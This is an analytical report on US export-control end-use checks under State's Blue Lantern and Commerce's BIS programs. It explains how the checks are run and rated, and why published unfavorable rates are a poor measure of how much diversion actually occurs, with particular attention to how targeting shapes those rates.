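# What unfavorable end-use check rates reveal about diversion, and what follows for sampling AI use

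## How US end-use checks work

An end-use check is an inquiry by US officials into a foreign party to an export, and it usually includes a visit. The party may be the final user of the goods, the buyer, or a firm that only passes them on. Officials check whether the party is a real and legitimate business and, once the goods have arrived, whether they are where they should be and are being used as the buyer declared. The State Department and the Commerce Department each run their own program, and some of the results are published as the percentage of checks rated "unfavorable".

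End-use checks are one part of the US export control system. Most US exports need no individual permission, but sensitive items need an export authorization. This can be a license, which the exporter applies for and which ties an item to particular recipients, or a license exception, which is a standing permission in the regulations for sales that meet set conditions. The department in charge depends on the item, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The State Department controls defense articles, which have an inherently military application. The Commerce Department controls dual-use goods, which have both military and commercial applications and include advanced computer chips. Since 2020, Commerce has also controlled most firearms that are not fully automatic.

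Diversion is the movement of an exported item to a user, place or use that the authorization does not allow. In 2023 the killers of an Ecuadorian presidential candidate used a US firearm that had been legally exported to Peru under a Commerce license. The diversion happened later, when the gun crossed into Ecuador, which the license did not cover. Export records stop at the licensed destination, so someone has to check in person to detect a diversion like this one.

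### The two programs

The State Department's program, Blue Lantern, began in 1990 as a system of targeted checks on commercial arms exports, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its present legal basis is section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act, added by Congress in 1996 and titled *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services* in the U.S. Code. That section requires the President to run a program that gives "reasonable assurance" that recipients meet US requirements on use, transfer and security, and that the articles serve the purpose for which they were provided. The program must follow the standards for identifying high-risk exports. The President has delegated the job to State for commercial sales, and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring* (2022), every export that State authorizes is subject to Blue Lantern. Officials may check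 any of these exports, but they visit very few. Arms that the US government itself transfers to foreign partners go through a separate channel, where State relies mainly on the Defense Department to notice possible violations, as GAO reported in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the checks at the Commerce Department. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The relevant section of the U.S. Code, *Enforcement*, includes prelicense inspections and post-shipment verifications in a list of powers that also covers carrying firearms and making arrests. Neither this section nor the one that authorizes Blue Lantern requires anyone to estimate how much diversion takes place. Officials run the checks to prevent and catch violations, and the percentages are a by-product.

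State relies mainly on embassy staff to make the visits, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on export control officers, who are special agents with diplomatic appointments abroad. The BIS page *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven such posts: two each in Beijing and Frankfurt, and one each in Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul and Helsinki. Each officer covers a region. Where no officer is available, BIS sends a "Sentinel" team of agents from the United States on a trip of about two weeks, or asks diplomats at the local embassy to do the check.

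Both programs run checks at more than one stage of an export. Officials make a pre-license check before the government decides on a license application, to find out whether the foreign party is genuine. They make a post-shipment verification after delivery, to find the item and see how the recipient uses it. Blue Lantern also has a third type, made after the license is issued but before the goods leave. At the pre-license stage there is nothing yet to divert, so an unfavorable result may well prevent a diversion but cannot show that one occurred.

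The mix of pre-license and post-shipment checks differs between State and BIS. GAO found that most of the 376 checks State made on firearms in fiscal years 2017 to 2019 included a pre-license check. At BIS, about 97 percent of all checks in fiscal 2025 were post-shipment verifications. Unfavorable rates from the two programs may therefore describe different kinds of events.

Some post-shipment verifications do not reach the person who ends up with the goods, because officials may check any party to the transaction. If they check a freight forwarder (a company that arranges transport for others), they may confirm only that it is handing the item on properly.

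### One BIS check in five steps

*Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, gives the fullest public account of how a BIS check proceeds. It covers checks connected to Russia and Belarus and divides the process into five steps. Suppose an American firm has shipped controlled electronics to a distributor in Istanbul.

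In the first step, targeting, an export compliance specialist at BIS searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for transactions that look risky. BIS issues a targeting strategy each year for this purpose. The specialist selects the Istanbul shipment and submits it for approval.

The specialist then notifies the Turkish government, the distributor or both that a check is coming, and the export control officer schedules the visit with the embassy and the host government. Meanwhile, the specialist tries to get the paperwork from the American exporter: the license with its conditions, the bill of lading, the purchase order or invoice, and if possible a picture or technical description of the product. The officer can use these to compare what left the United States with what is on site. BIS does not require the specialist to obtain these documents.

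The officer then visits the distributor to account for the electronics and confirm that their use matches the authorization. If the distributor has already sold them, the officer needs evidence of where they went. The officer collects documents and photographs, writes a trip report and recommends a rating.

In the fourth step, documentation, the specialist has five days from the check to enter the results in BIS's case management system, along with a recommended rating and any follow-up it calls for. A supervisor, who has not been to Istanbul, reviews the entry and decides the final rating based on what is in the file.

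The last step is reporting, in which BIS responds to a bad result by placing the distributor on a list, opening a lead for investigators, or both.

End-use checks can take months. BIS guidance allows 14 days from the request for a pre-license check and 60 days for a post-shipment verification. GAO found that the records of firearms checks closed in fiscal years 2021 to 2023 stayed open for an average of 159 days for pre-license checks and 91 days for post-shipment verifications. These averages exclude the third of records that supervisors opened and closed on the same day. They include the wait for a supervisor's approval, and because the system has no field for the date of the visit, GAO could not tell whether the officers or the supervisors were slow.

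### The ratings and what follows from them

BIS uses three ratings. A check is *favorable* when the end user is using the item in line with the license and the regulations. It is *unfavorable* when the officer finds facts that are inconsistent with the authorization, such as diversion, unauthorized use by the proper recipient, or other breaches of the rules. It is *unverified* when the officer could not complete the check, or when the check left it unclear whether the party is legitimate or where the item went. In its reply to the inspector general's audit, BIS counted unfavorable and unverified checks together as "non-favorable", which is easy to misread as "unfavorable".

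In its published Blue Lantern figures, the State Department counts a refusal to cooperate, or a failure to confirm that the foreign party exists, among the causes of an unfavorable result. BIS would generally call such a case unverified.

BIS does nothing further after a favorable rating. After an unfavorable rating, the specialist must put the parties on an internal watch list and create an investigative lead. The watch list triggers closer screening when a listed party's name appears on a license application. Investigators use the lead to decide whether a violation may have occurred and whether to open a criminal or administrative case. An unverified rating also puts the parties on the watch list, and the specialist may nominate them for the public Unverified List.

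The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) to persons listed* allows BIS to add a party to that public list if BIS cannot complete a check satisfactorily for reasons outside the US government's control. For instance, the party may be unable to show what became of the goods, or officials may be unable to find the party. The host government may also have refused to cooperate, which need not be the party's fault. Once a party is on the list, exporters can no longer use license exceptions to supply it. Before supplying goods that need no license, they must get a signed statement from the party declaring the end use, end user and destination, and agreeing to cooperate with checks on its transactions of the past five years. The party normally has to pass a check to come off the list.

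The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats an unverified party as a risk but does not call it a violator. In a 2025 rule adding names to the Unverified List, BIS explained that it may lack the information to put such a party on the Entity List, its more severe blacklist.

In practice, these consequences often did not follow. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed every unfavorable or unverified check related to Russia and Belarus from fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Of the 38 unfavorable checks, 7 had no investigative lead. Among the 94 unverified checks, specialists had left 15 entities off the watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. Only 8 of the 94 led to a listing on the Unverified List. In one case, a company supposedly based in Hong Kong did not answer the request for a check and had no premises there. It was recommended for listing, but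 nobody nominated it. The length of the Unverified List is therefore a poor measure of the number of failed checks, and an even poorer measure of the amount of diversion.

State can similarly deny an application or return it without action, remove a party from a license, add the party to its own watch list, or refer the case to its compliance office.

### How many checks, and who audits them

In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists 54 pre-license checks and 1,786 post-shipment verifications. Export control officers made about 88 percent of the checks. BIS also processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, but dividing checks by applications would not give the share of applications checked, because BIS also checks shipments that needed no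 license.

The State Department's Blue Lantern program is smaller. In fiscal 2025, the department began checks on more than 390 authorizations or applications in 82 countries and closed more than 350 cases, according to a summary of its annual report by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department's watch list held about 295,000 entities, and staff reviewed 173,514 name matches against it during the year.

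State and Commerce are easier to compare on firearms. GAO calculated that State's checks in fiscal years 2017 to 2019 equaled 1.2 percent of the license applications it decided, and that Commerce's checks in fiscal years 2021 to 2023 equaled 1.6 percent.

Outsiders seldom see more than such totals. The U.S. Code requires BIS to keep information from licensing and enforcement confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing it is in the national interest. BIS cannot use this rule to withhold information from Congress or GAO, which is why much of what the public knows about individual checks comes from GAO's reports. Most of the rest comes from the inspectors general, who are independent auditors within each department.

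Even auditors see the checks only at second hand. For its 2026 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed staff and examined the files of 157 checks: all 132 rated unfavorable or unverified, and 25 favorable ones that the auditors picked by judgment. An auditor can tell from a file that a favorable rating lacks support, but the file will look fine if the officer was shown the right crate and never learned that its contents had been swapped.

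### From a share of checks to a share of exports

Policymakers would most like to know the prevalence of diversion, which is the share of all transactions in a stated population that end in diversion, whether or not anyone finds out. The programs instead measure the share of checks that end in a certain rating.

The published unfavorable rate can differ widely from the prevalence of diversion, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there are 10,000 shipments in a year, and officials check 100 that look suspicious. They rate 20 unfavorable, so the published rate is 20 percent. Assume the other 80 were not diverted. If all 20 were diverted and no unchecked shipment was, the prevalence is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 percent. If officials suspected the wrong companies and 3,000 of the 9,900 unchecked shipments were also diverted, the prevalence is just over 30 percent. If the 20 unfavorable ratings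 instead went to firms that refused to let officials in but still had the goods, untouched, the checks found no diversion. The published rate is 20 percent in all three cases, so telling them apart requires more information about the checks.

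## What the published rates count

In most recent years the State Department has rated roughly a quarter to a third of its Blue Lantern checks unfavorable. Officials found diversion in very few of those cases. More often a foreign company refused to cooperate, or officials learned something that made them distrust it. BIS publishes much less about its results, and one set of BIS checks can yield a rate of 6 percent or 20 percent depending on which ratings one counts.

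### Blue Lantern results by year

The State Department reports to Congress on Blue Lantern every year. The table uses figures from the summaries of those reports that the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg writes for exporters. For 2018, 2020 and 2025, the firm gave a percentage but no count of unfavorable cases, so the table's counts for those years are that percentage multiplied by the number of cases closed. The table has no row for 2023.

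| Fiscal year | Checks started | Cases closed | Unfavorable | Unfavorable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 466 | 585 | about 170 | 29% |
| 2019 | 187 | 181 | probably 80 | 44% |
| 2020 | 272 | 181 | 43 | 24% |
| 2021 | 281 | 256 | 77 | 30% |
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 67 | 30% |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 123 | 36% |
| 2025 | more than 390 | more than 350 | about 95 | 27% |

The 2019 figure is a reconstruction. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg began its summary by stating that more than 40 percent of the cases closed that year had problems, but later wrote that 101 of 181 were unfavorable, which is 55.8 percent. "More than 40 percent" would be an unusual way to describe 55.8 percent, so 101 was most likely the number of favorable cases. That would leave 80 unfavorable cases, or 44 percent, which fits the opening statement.

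The firm's summaries show other signs of copying errors. They give 181 closed cases for both 2019 and 2020, which may be a coincidence. One summary puts the 2021 unfavorable rate for South and Central Asia at 30 percent, and the next puts it at 17 percent. The 2021 totals of 175 favorable and 77 unfavorable cases are more reliable, because GAO got the same numbers from State.

GAO also lists four cases from 2021 that State closed as "no action", a label it can use when embassy staff cannot complete a check for logistical reasons that do not reflect badly on the foreign party. State therefore has a category for inconclusive checks, but it is very small and excludes refusals.

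Between 2018 and 2019, closed cases fell from 585 to 181 and the unfavorable share rose from 29 to 44 percent. These changes are hard to interpret because State changed its counting method in 2019. Until then, according to GAO, State counted every license application that a check's findings could indirectly affect. If officials checked a freight forwarder named on ten pending applications and found nothing wrong, that one check could have added ten favorable results. State now counts only applications with a direct bearing on the check, and it explained that irrelevant cases could give false assurance of favorable results. The new method probably accounts for some of the rise in the unfavorable share, but the published totals don't show how much.

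The cases closed in a year also include checks started in earlier years. In 2024, State closed 341 cases but started only 292, so a rate for 2024 partly describes transactions that officials flagged in 2023 or earlier.

In the early 2000s, officials made 400 to 600 checks a year, and roughly 50 to 100 were unfavorable, according to State Department data obtained by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). That puts the rate between 8 and 25 percent, lower than in every year in the table except 2020. But the early data predate the 2019 change in method, so we can't conclude from the comparison that foreign buyers have become less reliable.

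### Why State rates a check unfavorable

State also reports the reasons for its unfavorable ratings. A dash in the table below means that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg did not list the reason for that year. It does not mean zero, because some of the lists cover only the leading reasons.

| Reason | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory information, or party judged unreliable | 52 | 40 | 21 | 47 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
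| Refusal to cooperate | 68 | 4 | 5 | 29 | 25 | 32 | 55 |
| Unlicensed party | 12 | 22 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 22 | – |
| Order or receipt of goods not confirmed | 54 | 13 | 6 | 7 | – | 10 | 20 |
| No secure storage | 7 | 1 | 3 | 8 | – | 11 | 5 |
| Unauthorized re-export or retransfer | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Existence of party not confirmed | 3 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 | 9 |
| *Reasons listed* | 199 | 86 | 47 | 106 | 61 | 107 | 118 |
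| *Unfavorable cases* | about 170 | probably 80 | 43 | 77 | 67 | 123 | about 95 |

Most of these reasons concern the foreign party's character or paperwork. "Derogatory information" is anything officials learn that suggests the party is an unreliable recipient. An "unlicensed party" is a foreign firm that takes part in the deal without being named on the license. When the problem is storage, the goods may be in the right place but poorly secured. According to GAO, a favorable result gives State some confidence that the foreign party has the knowledge and ability to protect sensitive technology, and a company can fall short of that standard without having misused anything.

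The category closest to diversion is unauthorized re-export or retransfer. Re-export means sending the item on to another country, and retransfer means giving it to a new user or putting it to a new use in the same country. State recorded four such cases among its 123 unfavorable results in fiscal 2024. Over the five years 2019 to 2022 and 2024, it recorded 18 among 1,185 closed cases, about 390 of which were unfavorable. That is 1.5 percent of closed cases, compared with an unfavorable rate of 33 percent.

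State does not seem to count even these 18 cases as diversion. *Blue Lantern End Use Monitoring Report*, a summary of the fiscal 2022 results in the trade newsletter Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, reports three unauthorized re-exports or retransfers and, in the same sentence, no potential or actual diversion. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports four unauthorized transfers and no diversion for 2021, and its 2019 summary reports five unauthorized transfers and no diversion. State evidently uses "diversion" more narrowly, perhaps for a deliberate scheme to get arms to a forbidden buyer. All of these cases are diversion in the broader sense of any unauthorized move, so whether Blue Lantern found "no diversion" depends on which meaning the writer intends.

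The true number of diversions among the checked cases could be higher than 18, because goods may have gone to someone else when officials cannot confirm that the buyer received them. There were at least 36 cases of unconfirmed orders or receipts in the same five years. Counting all of them as diversions would bring the total to 54, or 4.6 percent of the 1,185 closed cases, but this is surely too high, because an unconfirmed order at the pre-license stage usually means that the supposed buyer never placed it, and nothing has shipped. However, the 1,185 cases include those pre-license checks, so the share of diversions among post-shipment checks alone would be higher. The firm's summaries do not separate the two types of check.

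State's response to the cases is another clue to how serious they were. According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, State referred 7 of the 67 unfavorable cases of 2022 to its compliance office or to law enforcement. In 2019 it referred eight. So in both years about nine in ten unfavorable findings led to an administrative step, such as a denied application or a watch-list entry, without a referral for a possible violation. These steps can still affect many applications. In 2019 State recommended denying more than 130 license applications, returning them or removing a party from them, well above the number of unfavorable cases.

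The reasons listed for 2025 add up to 118, although State rated only about 95 cases unfavorable. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not explain the surplus, but presumably one case can have several reasons. A company that refuses to answer questions will often also leave officials unable to confirm its order, and State would then record both. Reasons also outnumbered cases in 2021, by 106 to 77. In 2022 and 2024 there were fewer reasons than cases, so the firm's lists for those years must be incomplete.

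Because one case can involve several reasons, a reason's share of cases differs from its share of the listed reasons. Refusal to cooperate accounts for 55 of the 118 reasons in 2025, or 47 percent. If State recorded it no more than once per case, it was present in 55 of about 95 unfavorable cases, or 58 percent. In the other 40 or so cases, about 11 percent of all those closed, State reached an unfavorable rating without any refusal. Whatever suspicion a refusal deserves, the 27 percent unfavorable rate mostly counts companies that would not cooperate, so it is not the share of buyers caught doing something wrong.

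### Three rates from the same 676 checks

The Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS completed 676 end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 of them favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. There are three reasonable ways to calculate a rate from these numbers.

Dividing the 38 unfavorable checks by all 676 gives 5.6 percent, the share of checks in which officials found facts that contradicted the authorization. Dividing by all 676 groups the 94 unverified checks with those that found nothing wrong, although officials don't know whether anything was wrong in them.

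Excluding the unverified checks gives 38 out of 582, or 6.5 percent. This is the share of conclusive checks that had a bad result. It would also be a fair estimate for all the checked parties if the unverified parties were no worse than the others, but that is hard to believe because the unverified parties include a company with no premises at its stated address.

Of 676 BIS checks, 132 (19.5 percent) were either unfavorable or unverified, meaning BIS could not vouch for the transaction. This combined rate is the closest BIS equivalent to State's unfavorable rate, because State counts refusals and unconfirmed parties as unfavorable. BIS's 5.6 percent unfavorable rate leaves out the unverified checks, so it is not comparable to State's 27 or 36 percent.

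If the favorable ratings were all correct, the true violation rate in this group would be between 5.6 and 19.5 percent, depending on how many of the unverified parties had committed violations. That rate would include violations of every kind, not only diversions.

The terms "non-favorable" and "unfavorable" are easy to confuse, and even the auditors restated BIS's combined "non-favorable" figure as "unfavorable". On these 676 checks, the same mistake would raise the apparent rate of unfavorable findings from 5.6 to 19.5 percent.

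According to a 2004 GAO audit, the Commerce Department's BIS rated 82 percent of its checks in "countries of concern" favorable in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. These were destinations that the US government thought posed a security risk. In the Russia-related group twenty years later, 80 percent were favorable. The similarity may be a coincidence rather than a sign of a stable rate of good behavior, because the earlier checks took place in the risky countries themselves, while many of the later ones concerned traders elsewhere whom officials suspected of supplying Russia.

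There is no recent figure of this kind for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as a whole. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* does not break the year's end-use checks down into favorable, unfavorable and unverified. The report does include the claim that US export controls ensured that sensitive items "were not diverted to parties of concern". No set of end-use checks could support such a sweeping claim, and without the results readers cannot tell how many checks went badly.

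The Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, which became law in August 2025, requires the Commerce Department to report to congressional committees every year on license applications for exports to certain blacklisted companies. The reports, the first of which was due in August 2026, must include the date, location and result of end-use checks. Because they go to the committees, the law does not in itself give the public a rate. It also covers only companies that are on the Entity List or a similar list of military end users, and that are located or do business in countries under a US arms embargo. A failure rate for that group would be very weak evidence about ordinary distributors in places such as Istanbul or Singapore.

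### Firearms checks under State and Commerce

Firearms seem to offer the best comparison of the two departments, because Commerce took over most of them from State in 2020. GAO collected both departments' results. State made 376 firearms checks in fiscal years 2017 to 2019 and rated 73 percent favorable, so about 27 percent were unfavorable. Commerce made 310 in fiscal years 2021 to 2023 and rated 92 percent favorable, so 8 percent were unfavorable or unverified.

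GAO warns against comparing the periods directly, so the change in rates does not establish that Commerce is easier to satisfy or that gun buyers became more honest. State's checks include the fully automatic weapons that it still controls, while Commerce's include items such as long-barreled shotguns that it controlled before the transfer. GAO could not isolate the firearms that moved from one department to the other. A State license may name only one end user, but a Commerce license may name several, so the same number of licenses can represent different numbers of buyers. GAO also left out any checks that Commerce made on firearms exported without a license.

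The difference in ratings complicates other comparisons but matters less here, because Commerce's 8 percent includes unverified checks. Both figures therefore count parties that officials could not confirm.

The timing of the checks probably matters a lot. Most of State's firearms checks included a pre-license check, while most of Commerce's were post-shipment verifications. Licensing has already removed some of the worst buyers before a post-shipment check, so Commerce's unfavorable rate would be expected to be lower even if the two departments were equally strict. However, Commerce does not seem to have screened its applicants more severely. It approved 94 percent of firearms applications in those years, while State had approved 82 percent.

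Geography could also explain part of the difference between State's and Commerce's rates, but not all of it. Africa was among the three regions where State made most of its firearms checks, and 40 percent of the checks there were unfavorable. Commerce's top three included Europe instead of Africa. But even State's lowest regional rate, in the Western Hemisphere, was 13 percent, so no reweighting of its regions could bring its average down to Commerce's 8 percent.

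State's own later results make it harder to blame the gap on a lenient Commerce Department. According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, State closed 36 firearms checks in fiscal 2022 and rated three of them unfavorable, which is also 8 percent. By then State checked only the weapons still under its control, mostly fully automatic ones, whose buyers are presumably more often armies and police forces than gun shops. With only three unfavorable cases, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 22 percent, but 27 percent would not fit well. So the rate under State seems to have fallen too, and a change in what officials were checking explains this at least as well as a change in who was doing it.

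### Did compliance improve in 2025?

Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025 the Blue Lantern unfavorable rate fell from 36 to 27 percent. Chance is an unlikely explanation on its own. If every check in both years had the same probability of an unfavorable result, a gap this wide would appear only about once in a hundred times. (The calculation treats the checks as independent. If several of them concerned the same company, chance could produce larger swings.)

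A shift in the regional mix does not seem to explain the fall either. Applying each region's 2024 unfavorable rate to the regional mix of new checks in 2025 gives an overall rate of about 36 percent, the same as the actual 2024 rate. This test is rough because the checks State started in a year are not the same as the cases it closed. With the 2025 regional rates, the same calculation gives 23 percent rather than the 27 percent State reported. Still, the fall appears to have happened within regions, above all in Europe, where the rate dropped from 41 to 22 percent.

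Nevertheless, the reasons for the unfavorable ratings do not suggest that behavior improved. Refusals to cooperate rose from 32 to 55. Cases in which officials could not confirm an order or a delivery rose from 10 to 20, and cases in which they could not confirm that the company existed rose from 1 to 9. Derogatory information was cited slightly more often. Of the reasons listed in both years, only insecure storage became less common, falling from 11 to 5. It is strange that the number of unfavorable cases fell by nearly 30 while almost every listed reason became more common.

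What Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg left off the 2025 list may partly explain how the total fell while refusals rose. In 2024, 22 cases involved an unlicensed party, four involved an unauthorized transfer, and at least 16 more had no listed reason. If most such cases disappeared in 2025, that could account for the drop. State may also have begun to record more reasons for each case. Either way, refusals rose from about 9 percent of closed cases to about 16 percent, which makes the program an awkward example of better compliance.

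State also started a third more checks in 2025 than in 2024. The published figures do not rule out that the additional checks went to less suspicious companies, which would lower the unfavorable rate even if no company changed its behavior.

The regional rates are much less stable than the overall one, as these percentages of unfavorable cases show:

| Region | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
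|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 32 | 17 | 23 | 38 | 31 | 41 | 22 |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 5 | 59 | 34 | 17 | 31 | 36 | 23 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 46 | 47 | 12 | 38 | 33 | 55 | 33 |
| Western Hemisphere | 32 | 8 | 22 | 13 | 0 | 14 | 17 |
| South and Central Asia | 81 | 25 | 44 | 30 | 50 | 17 | 50 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 41 | 93 | 33 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

In South and Central Asia, the unfavorable rate rose from 17 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2025, but both figures rest on few checks. The region accounted for only 2 percent of the 292 checks that State started in 2024, or about six. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg gives the exact 2024 rate as 16.7 percent, which is one case in six. If one more company had failed to respond, the rate would have been 33 percent. State started about 16 checks in the region in 2025, so each case still changes the rate by about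 six percentage points.

Sub-Saharan Africa is similar. It received three new checks in 2024, about 1 percent of the total, and its published unfavorable rate of 40 percent could come from as few as five closed cases, two of them unfavorable. The 2019 rate was 93.3 percent, which requires at least 15 closed cases, 14 of them unfavorable. State started only three or four checks in Africa that year, so most of the closed cases must have begun earlier, probably in 2018, when Africa received a fifth of all new checks. One batch of related cases may have closed together.

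For 2022, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady* gives rates of 50 percent for South and Central Asia, 40 percent for sub-Saharan Africa and 33 percent for the Middle East and North Africa. The Washington newsletter nevertheless described the Middle East and North Africa as the region with the highest rate. This may be a mistake, or State may have sensibly set aside the regions with only a handful of checks.

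Figures for individual countries are rarer and smaller still. Export Law Blog published counts of unfavorable findings by country for fiscal years 2002 to 2004, released through a freedom-of-information request. Malaysia had the most, with 15 in three years, followed by Bolivia with 10. According to FAS, seven cases involving Bolivia closed in fiscal 2004 alone, so its high ranking depended largely on a single year. Britain, Canada and Germany had four findings each, the same as Pakistan. The counts do not include the number of checks in each country, so they cannot show whether British buyers were as unreliable as Pakistani ones or whether officials had checked many more British buyers.

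## How targeting affects the rate

State and BIS choose transactions to check because something about them looks risky. The usual inference is that the unfavorable rate must therefore exaggerate diversion. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Officials check transactions that look risky.
2. Transactions that look risky end in diversion more often than other transactions do.
3. So diversion is more common among checked transactions than among all exports, and the published rate overstates it.

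The argument assumes that a visit reveals any diversion. If officials miss half of the diverted goods they check, the rate may be too low even for the checked group. The two premises also have problems, and the conclusion depends heavily on which exports we consider.

### How State chooses its cases

Congress built targeting into Blue Lantern by tying the program, in the U.S. Code, to the standards for identifying high-risk exports. GAO reports that State may pick a transaction because an analyst notices a warning flag about the end user, the goods, the country or the shipment. A licensing officer, another State office or another agency, such as the Defense Department, may also refer a case. State may also pick a transaction because a name on the application matches its watch list, which includes parties with an unfavorable check or a poor compliance record. According to the National Law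 Review's *Blue Lantern Report FY2020*, a summary of State's report for that year, the checks focus on unfamiliar foreign parties, sensitive technology and unusual shipping patterns.

State stresses that its reviews are not random and that it selects the transactions most at risk of diversion or misuse, according to Mark Jensen's summary for exporters of the program's reports for fiscal years 2009 to 2011. A sample chosen this way does not establish that the areas with the most unfavorable results are those where companies depart furthest from State's expectations, though Jensen inferred this. If analysts check every slightly odd order from one region but only the very worst from another, the second region can have the higher unfavorable rate even if its companies are more honest overall.

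A single company can also change a rate substantially. Export Law Blog reported that 27 percent of State's European checks in fiscal 2012 were unfavorable, one of the highest shares of any region, although Europe's share had historically been among the lowest. State attributed this mainly to thirty unfavorable checks on one entity, which had not cooperated enough and had raised concerns about stockpiling. At the time, State still counted every application that a finding could affect, so this was probably one investigation counted thirty times. The blog reports 820 checks worldwide that year, of which 20 percent, or about 164, were unfavorable. Without the thirty, the worldwide rate would have been 17 percent.

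Risky transactions may not be diverted more often, because "risky" can mean either that diversion is likely or that it would do great harm. A missile part on its way to an ally's air force may deserve a check because of the potential harm alone. An unfamiliar buyer is risky in a third sense, which is that State doesn't know much about it, though most new customers may be honest. Of the signs that State uses, a bad record is the most direct evidence that a party will misbehave.

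The Commerce Department's early criteria mixed likelihood and harm in the same way. GAO found in its 2004 audit that the department chose post-shipment checks by destination, item, end use and parties, and gave priority to what it called "choke-point" technologies. These were items that would significantly advance a sought-after weapons system, or that terrorists or states seeking weapons of mass destruction were trying to buy. Demand from such buyers makes diversion more likely, but an item's contribution to a weapons system mostly affects how harmful diversion would be. About 72 percent of the checks that GAO reviewed for fiscal years 2000 to 2002 involved choke-point items.

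### How well warning signs predict violations

There is a little direct evidence on how targeting affects the rate in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check Performance* (2020), though the audit was mainly about something else. Auditors ran their own searches of export records, and BIS then looked into what they flagged.

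One search compared the names and countries in the records with three BIS lists of restricted parties and found more than 1,300 potential matches. BIS reviewed 40 of them. In 39, the listed party and the company receiving the goods had different addresses, and BIS took no further action. The other was a potential violation that BIS already knew about.

Another search concerned the Strategic Trade Authorization, a license exception that lets exporters ship certain items to 44 countries without a license. The auditors found 46 exports bound for one of these countries that had a recipient or intermediary tied to a country outside the group. Analysts look for odd routes like these. Two of the 46 were already part of enforcement cases, and three produced new investigative leads. Most of the rest were either allowed by the regulations or flagged because the exporter had typed the wrong country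 code.

The auditors also found nine exports sent under the same exception to countries where it did not apply, after an automatic block in the filing system failed. Four were already part of enforcement cases, and three produced new leads.

BIS thought it worth pursuing 1 in 40 exports flagged for a name match, 5 in 46 flagged for an odd route and 7 in 9 flagged for a forbidden destination. These numbers are small, a lead is not a proven violation, and no one reviewed a comparison group of unflagged exports. Still, the differences matter for the usual argument that targeted checks overstate the rate of diversion. A program that selects mostly on name matches could check a group hardly worse than average, while one that selects on forbidden destinations would check mostly violators. We can't say how far the resulting rate overstates diversion without knowing which signs drove the selection.

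The fiscal 2025 figures in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* imply that State reviewed about 440 name matches for every authorization it began to check. Many of the matches presumably involve a different company with a similar name, or the same company on many applications. Either way, a match alone does not trigger a check, and analysts must be choosing most of the targets by judgment.

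If analysts rank transactions well and check the most suspicious first, the unfavorable rate should fall as a program expands, because each additional check goes to a less suspicious transaction. At the State Department, the rate appeared to rise instead. *State's End-Use Checks Produce More "Unfavorable" Results* (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, 2012) reported that checks rose from 774 in fiscal 2009 to a record 1,046 in fiscal 2010. The unfavorable share of closed cases rose from 13 to 21 percent, or from about 84 cases to about 152.

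If the counts were reliable, this would be decent evidence that State wasn't working down a well-ordered list. But Export Law Blog, drawing on State's report for fiscal 2012, gives only 536 checks for 2010, about half the earlier number. By that count, the program shrank and the unfavorable rate rose, as expected if the list was well ordered. State may have changed how it counted checks between the two reports, in which case the 2009 total isn't comparable with 536 either.

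Even consistent counts might not settle the question. If suspicious transactions greatly outnumber the checks State can carry out, it could double the number of checks and still not reach the less suspicious transactions.

### How BIS specialists choose

The specialists who select BIS's checks are supposed to follow its annual targeting guidance, *End-Use Monitoring Targeting Priorities and Guidelines*. For its May 2026 audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who choose them. Most did not indicate whether they used the guidance, and one was not familiar with it. The auditors concluded that most of the specialists "did not know about or use" it. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the interview answers they describe, since a specialist can use the guidance without mentioning it.

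The specialists differed in how they selected transactions to check. One searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Some looked up whether the parties had earlier violations, and others did not describe doing so consistently. None used a risk assessment to decide which transactions in their region to check, and none kept records of the analysis behind their choices, so nobody can determine why they chose one shipment over another.

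The tools make consistency difficult. Specialists go through millions of shipping records using manual searches and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". The systems can't pick out shipments by warning signs. Some new specialists lack the clearance to search certain systems themselves, so they review spreadsheets pulled by more experienced colleagues, whose choice of filters limits what the new specialists can find. Other BIS offices also refer companies for checks based on intelligence, but there is no written procedure for these referrals. Supervisors told the auditors that they reviewed the entries for accuracy but did not mention checking whether the selections followed the priorities.

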